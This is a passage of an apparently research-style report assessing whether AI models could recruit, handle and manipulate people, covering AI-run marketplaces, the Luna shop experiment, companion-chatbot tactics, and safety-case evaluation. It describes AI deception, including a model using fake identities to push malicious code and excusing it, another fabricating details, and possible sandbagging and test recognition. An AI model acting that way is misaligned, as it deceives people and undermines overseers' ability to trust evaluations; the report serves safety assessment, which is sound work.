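Burkett's questions about a source's conduct mostly test the first two jobs, while the maintenance stage of grooming is mainly about fear and secrecy. Fraud gangs reserve the last phase for senior staff, which suggests they find managing a committed victim harder than persuading someone to commit.

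### Hiring and instructing strangers

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. An agent can search for workers by skill, location and price, post a task, and pay through escrow, which holds the money until the job is done. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

Workers are easy to find there. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings two weeks after the launch. The listings had drawn 50,953 applications, and the median pay was $25 per worker. Requesters had posted 99 of the listings through channels meant for software, although a person can use those channels too.

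It is much less clear how often an AI is the employer. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from May, of which 676 were labeled "human" and 72 were labeled as an agent or bot. The labels are unreliable, since in the earlier sample the platform's data described all 99 listings posted through software channels as coming from a human. But the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, also said in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. In October, someone in Budapest earned $70 for holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but a Hungarian artist had set up the task.

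Pérez Colomé also describes a listing that offered €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason, but someone did it. People will evidently follow strange instructions for very little money when the act seems harmless.

This matters because some harmful projects could be split into tasks that each look innocent. The people doing them wouldn't need to be loyal or feel guilty, so most of the six jobs would be unnecessary. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore argues that these marketplaces must screen for dangerous combinations of harmless-looking steps. But splitting the work would do little for a manipulator who needs documents that only one employee can open.

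The ability to instruct and pay people is also becoming common in consumer software. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. A criminal could supply such an account, but a misaligned model would have to spend someone else's money, and the owner might notice.

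### An AI manager and its staff

An experimental shop in San Francisco offers the closest look at an AI directing the same people for months. In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs gave an AI agent named Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access, and put it in charge of opening a shop and running it profitably. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Fortune (2026) reports that another of the lab's agents hired a barista for a café in much the same way.

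Luna was worse at managing people than at hiring them. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking if someone could come in. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's own policy called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna gave the employee milder warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after the lab told it to search its memory and consider whether the employee was right for the job.

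Staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, though news reports called this the first time an AI had fired a human. The lab replayed the situation with other models and concluded that the most advanced ones would have reached the same decision, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. By then the shop's balance had fallen to $61,200. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that lab co-founder Lukas Petersson blamed the loss on Luna's leniency and poor business sense.

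Luna issued warnings about the lateness but did not follow them with firm action. The same weakness in a case officer could be disastrous, because a source who ignores precautions for weeks is likely to get caught.

Better tools can fix some of these faults. In Project Vend, an agent ran small shops in Anthropic's offices. After it lost money in the first phase, Andon Labs and Anthropic gave it a newer model, customer records and stock-tracking tools. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks then largely disappeared, but The Next Web notes that the agent remained worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and imposters. A manipulator's AI agent could also have good records, but they would not necessarily make it a better judge of people.

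Small differences in reliability matter a great deal over a long relationship. Suppose that a handler contacts a source once a week for a year, and that each contact carries a 2% risk of a mistake that ends the relationship. The chance of getting through the year is

0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35

With a risk of 0.5%, it is

0.995⁵² ≈ 0.77

A four-week test would hardly distinguish the two handlers, because the relationship would survive 92% of the time with one and 98% with the other. These rates are invented, and most of Luna's mistakes were ones a shop can survive. To estimate real rates, evaluators would need to run long trials and decide beforehand which mistakes count as fatal.

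Luna's employees were also much easier to manage than a source would be. They had ordinary jobs and nothing to hide, and Andon Labs itself employed them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would take risks for an AI with no company behind it.

### Checking what comes back

Many people who post tasks on RentAHuman ask for evidence that the work is done. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37.1% of listings required a photo, 30.9% required proof of identity, and 19.4% involved repeated checks or other repeated contact. Three-quarters of the listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot required physical action, proof of location or repeated contact, compared with 55.3% of those labelled human. This difference is only suggestive, because the agent listings came from just 20 account names and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing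 the data.

A request for proof does not show that anyone examines it. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed had no record of a worker being hired. One of them applied for a small job, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot, but never received a reply or payment.

A photo can show that someone held up a sign, but it is much weaker evidence that a stolen document is genuine. Intelligence services compare a source's reports with other information and ask questions whose answers they already know. A model could be good at the comparison because it can search everything the source has sent, but it may be too easy to fool. During the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's staff talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and a source inventing intelligence for money would try much harder to fool a model. Evaluators could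 test this by paying some participants to send a model true reports and others to send false ones, then counting how many of each it believed.

### Keeping someone from leaving

When a frightened source wants to stop, the handler has to calm them down and keep them from quitting. The closest evidence on AI doing this comes from companion chatbots, some of which try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye.

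In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The chatbots answered more than a third of these farewells with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults that reproduced these tactics, manipulative replies increased how much people engaged with the chat after saying goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral farewell.

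Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did. Some people stayed to find out what the chatbot had been hinting at, and others stayed to argue. The same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app. A companion app company might accept losing some users later in exchange for longer conversations now, but a handler who kept a source talking for ten more minutes and lost them the next month would have failed.

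Shi and colleagues found that people who choose to discuss their feelings with an AI rate its support highly, so a model might well be able to comfort a nervous source. However, none of these users was afraid of prison or ashamed of something they had done, and good emotional support could also help a source decide to stop. No published experiment has tested whether a model can relieve someone's guilt while keeping them at the task that causes it.

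### Reliance and isolation

A source who has nobody else to talk to is easier to keep and less likely to confess. The best evidence that chatbots can isolate people is the randomised study by Fréget and colleagues, in which daily personal conversations with an AI left people lonelier.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use.

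Lawsuits describe far more extreme withdrawal, but their contents are mostly allegations. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion service, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that after he began using its chatbots he became withdrawn, spent more and more time alone in his bedroom and quit his school basketball team. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. A judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish what caused the boy's withdrawal. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case went to trial.

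The research therefore supports a modest average effect, and the lawsuit raises the possibility of a severe one in vulnerable people. There is no good evidence that a model set out to isolate anyone in any of these cases. An AI handler that tried to isolate someone might have a stronger effect, or it might alarm the person by criticizing their friends.

### Secrecy and handovers

Luna sometimes withheld from applicants the fact that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that mentioning this in a job advertisement would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role".

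Luna was less reliable when it had to improvise. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, quoting NBC News, describes an email that Luna sent a reporter minutes after a phone call, in which it retracted a false statement about selling tea and admitted to "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". Andon Labs then switched to written messages, which it considered more reliable, but Luna made mistakes in writing too. Its first email to NBC News, sent before the call, had wrongly listed signing the lease among its duties. Such mistakes are harder to repair with an apology in espionage than in a shop, because a source whose safety depends on a cover story might panic.

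The technology creates its own secrecy problem. A case officer and a source can talk in a park without leaving a transcript, but a chatbot conversation normally leaves one with the company that runs the chatbot. Marketplaces are even more exposed. YeckehZaare and the other two researchers read hundreds of listings without logging in, so a recruiter who advertises there can hide a task's purpose but not the task itself.

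Handovers might be easier for an AI than for a case officer, because a new model can take over the old one's name, writing style and complete records. Something like this has happened at Andon Market. The Star says that Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and The Next Web says Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December the screen in the shop read "Claude Fable 5.2". The staff have therefore worked for at least two models under one name. Evaluators could switch models halfway through a trial and see whether participants noticed and kept working.

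There is even less evidence about how well an AI could end such a relationship. The experiment did not test whether an AI could part with someone without making an enemy, because people at Andon Labs carried out the dismissal.

### Meeting in person and offering protection

A case officer can look a source in the eye, pay them in cash and notice their hands trembling. Luna, the AI that runs a San Francisco store, needed employees for the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes them greeting customers and restocking shelves. *On Running a Real Business*, a page published in Luna's name, says they bring a warmth that a screen can't provide.

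Hired people are a limited substitute, because they can do only what someone has authorised them to do. In June, two visitors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty had no authority to take their money, and the purchase took about two weeks of emails. In espionage, an AI that hired someone to meet its source would also have to instruct and check that person and keep them quiet.

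Russia's use of Telegram to direct saboteurs suggests that some recruits can be handled without meetings. But human intermediaries often passed on the instructions, so the case doesn't show that a machine could handle recruits this way.

Protection is harder to replace. An intelligence service can promise a source a new life abroad because it has a government behind it, with passports and safe houses. A misaligned model has none of these, but it could still make the promise, and the source might not discover that it was false until they needed help. The promise might therefore be enough for a few months of cooperation, though a cautious source would ask for proof early.

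### If the source learns that the handler is a machine

SCSP's report warned that a source who discovered they had been dealing with a machine might break off contact. Some evidence supports this. Employees at Andon Market described having an AI boss as "nauseating" and "disgusting", according to Ynet. In the economic games described earlier, people also trusted other players less when they knew those players were language models. A source has more reason to object than either group, because they would learn that the friend who promised to look after them had never existed.

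Some people do become attached to a system they know is an AI. Users of Replika felt closer to their AI companion than to almost anyone else, and many of the people Shi and colleagues studied preferred an AI because they expected it to judge them less. That preference could be strong in someone who has done something shameful. But these users already knew they were talking to an AI, so their attachment doesn't show how someone would react to finding out after months of deception.

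The objection therefore applies mainly to misuse, because an employee who helps an AI assistant knows from the beginning that it is an AI. A source who discovers they were deceived might go straight to the police, but they might also stay, because by then they may depend on the money or fear exposure.

Researchers could study part of this safely by having participants do a dull task for several weeks under a handler they believe is human. Halfway through, the researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of them that the handler is an AI. Comparing how many people in each group keep working would show how much the discovery matters when the stakes are low.

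### Rating

Current models rate medium at hiring, instructing and paying people for simple, legitimate work. The evidence is moderately strong, because agents have done all of this in real businesses, though they made frequent mistakes and had people ready to step in.

Handling someone who knows that the work is dangerous or wrong is rated "unproven", and there is less direct evidence for it than for any other skill. No published study has followed a model that had to keep a frightened person working while also checking whether they were lying and hiding the relationship from others. The evidence on companion apps and shop staff covers these tasks one at a time, with people who had little to fear. A developer could reasonably treat handling as a possible weak point in a misaligned model, but would need long trials before relying on that weakness in a safety case. It would matter little in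 a safety case about misuse, because a human operator could take over once the target had agreed.

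## Combining the skills into a judgement about a model

A model that would handle frightened people badly could still cause some kinds of harm, because paying a stranger for a single act doesn't require handling anyone. Assessors therefore have to combine the ratings for the ten skills separately for each route to harm. They also have to keep track of the evidence behind each rating, since an untested skill is easily mistaken for one the model lacks.

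### Grading the evidence

The assessor starts by naming the harm and the actor. "Manipulation" is too broad to assess, but "a misaligned assistant gets an engineer to hand over a password" is specific enough. The next step is to list the known routes to that harm and mark which skills each one requires. Each skill then gets one of four grades, according to the best evidence available:

- Shown with people at low stakes: models have done it with real people who had little to lose.
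- Shown only in simulation: it has worked on simulated people or in an artificial environment.
- Argued but untested: there are reasons to expect or doubt the skill, but no direct test.
- Shown to be lacking: the model clearly failed, although skilled people tried hard to make it succeed.

The grade describes the evidence, while the rating describes how well models perform. A route is closed if tests show that the model lacks a skill the route requires. It is open if models have shown all the required skills under conditions close to the real ones. Any other route is unresolved, and the assessor should say so instead of treating it as closed.

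The table applies this to the leading models of late 2026. The last column gives the number of routes, out of three (cultivating an insider, accepting a long-term volunteer, and paying a stranger once), that require the skill.

| Skill | Rating | Grade of the best evidence | Required on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | High for finding people with access | Shown at low stakes | 1 of 3 |
| Reading motives and weaknesses | Unproven | Argued but untested | 2 of 3 |
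| Gaining access under a believable identity | Medium | Shown at low stakes | 1 of 3 |
| Building rapport | High if the target thinks the model is human, medium if not | Shown at low stakes | 1 of 3 |
| Incremental commitment | Medium in one conversation | Shown at low stakes | 0 of 3 |
| | Unproven over weeks | Argued but untested | |
| Making the pitch | High for requests that look harmless | Shown at low stakes | 2 of 3 |
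| | Unproven for requests that look dangerous | Argued but untested | |
| Handling | Medium for ordinary work | Shown at low stakes | 2 of 3 |
| | Unproven for dangerous work | Argued but untested | |
| Keeping the matter hidden from others | Unproven | Shown only in simulation | 2 of 3 |
| Planning over weeks | Unproven | Argued but untested | 2 of 3 |
| Noticing and calming suspicion | Medium with trusting people | Shown at low stakes | 1 of 3 |
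| | Unproven with wary people | Argued but untested | |

Four of these skills had no rating before. A believable identity rates medium because the disguised agent fooled nearly all of Gressel and colleagues' volunteers, but very few once they knew one partner was an AI. The best evidence for secrecy is that commercial filters flagged none of 250 simulated fraud conversations, but this does not show whether a curious colleague would notice them.

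The evidence on planning is indirect. Luna kept a shop running for months but lost track of its own rules. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. This evidence falls well short of showing that models lack the skill, because research differs from manipulation and stronger models have appeared since.

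Trusting volunteers accepted the disguised agent's simple excuses. A harder test of calming suspicion happened by accident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 mistook a real developer's software project for part of a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used a false identity to press the developer to accept a harmful change. When another developer noticed and gave a warning, the model passed the problem off as an honest mistake and kept trying. Nobody approved the change. The developers could inspect the code, so this failure is weak evidence of how the model would do with a lonely clerk. But the model did start deceiving a stranger whom nobody had told it to approach.

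No skill in the table is graded "shown to be lacking", so published evidence does not close any of the three routes. The route through a paid stranger requires only the pitch, and it is open if the act looks harmless and the model has money and somewhere to advertise. The route through a long-term volunteer requires four skills, and the route through a cultivated insider requires nine. Both are unresolved.

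For misuse, the assessor should cross out every skill that a person could supply. The model may then only need to find targets and build rapport, and it rates high on both.

### Why multiplying the stages can mislead

An assessor might prefer a single number. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attempt has six stages, each with a certain chance of success.

| Stage | Chance of success |
|---|---|
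| Finding someone with the right access | 0.5 |
| Getting an answer | 0.6 |
| Keeping the person in contact for weeks | 0.5 |
| Getting a small favour | 0.3 |
| Getting the harmful act | 0.2 |
| Keeping it quiet afterwards | 0.5 |

The chance of getting through all six with one target is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0045

or 0.45%. That may sound reassuring, but the chance of at least one success grows with the number of targets:

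20 targets: 1 − 0.9955²⁰ ≈ 0.09

1,000 targets: 1 − 0.9955¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

If the model approaches people one at a time, and each has a 2% chance of reporting the attempt and ending the whole effort, the chance that it succeeds first is

0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.02) ≈ 0.18

however many people it could reach. The same six figures can therefore lead to an answer of 9%, 99% or 18%, depending on facts about the deployment that the list of stages leaves out.

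The 0.45% is itself doubtful, because multiplying is correct only if each figure is the success rate among people who got through all the earlier stages. Separate tests usually recruit new participants for each stage. Someone who has answered a stranger, chatted for weeks and done a favour is probably more obliging than most, so more than 20% of such people might go on to the harmful act. Separate test results are compatible with a chance per target as high as 20%, or 44 times the product, if everyone who would commit the act would also get through the other five stages, and as low as zero if nobody would get through all six.

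The calculations for 20 and 1,000 targets also assume that attempts succeed or fail independently, like coin tosses. But the same model makes every attempt, so one cause can make them all fail. It might have a verbal habit that gives it away, or the developer's monitoring might recognise the pattern. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model has a flaw which ruins every attempt, and a 10% chance that it has no such flaw and succeeds with 4.5% of targets. The average is still 0.45% per target, but the chance of at least one success is now

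20 targets: 0.1 × (1 − 0.955²⁰) ≈ 0.06

1,000 targets: 0.1 × (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 0.10

With 1,000 targets, the shared flaw lowers the chance of at least one success from 99% to 10%. The expected number of successes remains 4.5, because a model without the flaw would succeed with about 45 people. An update that happened to remove the flaw would immediately raise the chance of at least one success from 10% to near certainty. Targets can also share causes of failure. If they work in the same office, one person's doubts may spread to the others.

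The least reliable figure is the 0.2 for the harmful act. No experiment has measured it, and 0.001 would be just as defensible. If it were 0.001 and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success among 1,000 targets would be about 2% instead of 99%. A safety case shouldn't depend on such a guess. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing defences, for example to estimate how much a developer gains by limiting how many people a model can contact.

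### What an inability argument must show

A developer who argues that a model could not cause a harm must show that, for every known way of causing it, the model falls well short on at least one necessary skill, even after serious efforts to elicit that skill.

The margin has to allow for chance. Suppose a model tried to get a harmful favour from 22 people, the number who completed Gressel and colleagues' trial, and none agreed. The true success rate could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. Evaluators would need to see no successes among about 300 people to bring that limit down to 1%.

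The judgement also has to allow for a model's progress between assessments. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that should warn the company if a model might reach a dangerous level of ability before its next full assessment. These thresholds are hard to set if nobody knows the upper limit of what the model can do. When METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and the results could not establish an upper limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Researchers testing manipulation have hardly begun to look for an upper limit.

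A serious effort to bring out a model's abilities means giving it what a determined user would. For manipulation, that includes memory across sessions, a budget, a version trained not to refuse, and advice from people who are good at winning others over. Google DeepMind acknowledges that outsiders may try much harder to bring out an ability than the company does when assessing risk, and says evaluations must be conservative for this reason.

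### How assessments go wrong

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Taking refusal for inability | The recorded failures are mostly refusals, and nobody tested a version without safeguards |
| Taking the average person for the most susceptible | The results give an average effect but not how it varied between people |
| Relying on an outdated model | The model in use is newer than the one tested, or has better memory and tools |
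| Forgetting the human accomplice | The model worked alone in the test, but the safety case covers misuse |
| Missing deliberate underperformance | Scores rise when the model seems to be unwatched, or after evaluators add noise to its weights |

A user may get around a refusal, as happened with Claude in the surveillance case. A safety case can still rely on refusals, but it must show that the safeguards work even when users try to get around them, which is a different argument from showing that the model lacks the skills.

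An average compliance rate can hide a small group of highly susceptible people. Suppose, with invented figures again, that 1% of people comply with a request. Everyone might have a 1% chance of complying, or one person in 50 might have a 50% chance and the rest no chance. A manipulator who could recognise the susceptible people would succeed half the time in the second case, but would gain nothing from choosing targets carefully in the first.

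The age of the tested model matters more when the result was a failure. If PaLM 2 could make students feel close to it, newer models probably can too, but a failure by GPT-4o in 2025 is only weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

Underperformance is the hardest source of error to rule out, as the dispute over the July incident shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic and AISI then each compared Mythos 5 with newer models, which showed far less of this behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. A low score on a test of ability raises the same doubt, although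 this comparison concerned what models choose to do.

### What developers test for

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. In the April 2026 version, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably result in severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

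The definition covers change "over the course of interactions with the model", which could include months of contact, but the tests are much narrower. King (2026) says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google bases its manipulation tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues. Those studies ended after a single conversation and small commitments. They also found that success in one domain did not predict success in another, so good behaviour on health questions is weak evidence about finance, and perhaps even weaker evidence about a workplace. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google plans to study audio, video and AI agents next, and is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations.

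If a model reaches none of Google's thresholds in such tests, the company accepts the risk, because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This is in substance an inability argument, but Google requires a formal safety case only after a model reaches a critical level. A model with several unproven skills could therefore pass without anyone having to argue that it lacks at least one of them. In Google's defence, a rule that held back every model with an untested skill would hold back all models, and the company also monitors models after release. Still, reporting "unresolved" separately from "below the threshold" would help.

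The manipulation threshold also applies only to misuse. For misalignment, Google watches for stealth and situational awareness, including the ability to get around basic oversight, but does not mention persuading the overseers. It considers the risk of misuse by its own staff to be controlled by measures such as background checks and access restrictions. A background check would do little to identify an honest employee whom a model might win over a year later. Access restrictions would help more, because they limit what that employee could give away.

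Other leading developers give manipulation a smaller place in their frameworks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would address it through other policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It has no separate threat model for manipulation, so manipulation would count only as a means to one of these risks.

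### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The misalignment part of the August report argues that, as of July 2026, Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. One of the eight claims in its main argument is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which is close to an inability argument. Others concern the models' training, their known misalignment and the company's monitoring.

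In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

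The review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it shows what outside experts thought of the company's written argument, without independent tests of the models. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text but did neither.

If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the judgement depends mostly on the claim about covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges in its report's limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than it thinks. Several of the ten skills are covert by nature, including secrecy and calming suspicion, and published tests have not shown that models lack these two.

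This does not contradict the finding that the risk was low. A catastrophe requires much more than one persuaded employee, and a model could be good at manipulating people but unable to do anything disastrous with the access it gained. But a developer can't cite the low overall risk as evidence that a model is unable to manipulate its staff.

Arguments from limited ability can also go out of date quickly. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" by August, and that its best task-based tests for automated research no longer challenged the models. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's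 Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from automated research had been low for the models of 15 July, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Manipulation is harder to test than research ability and may not advance at the same pace, but if it does, a three-month manipulation trial could be out of date by the time it ends.
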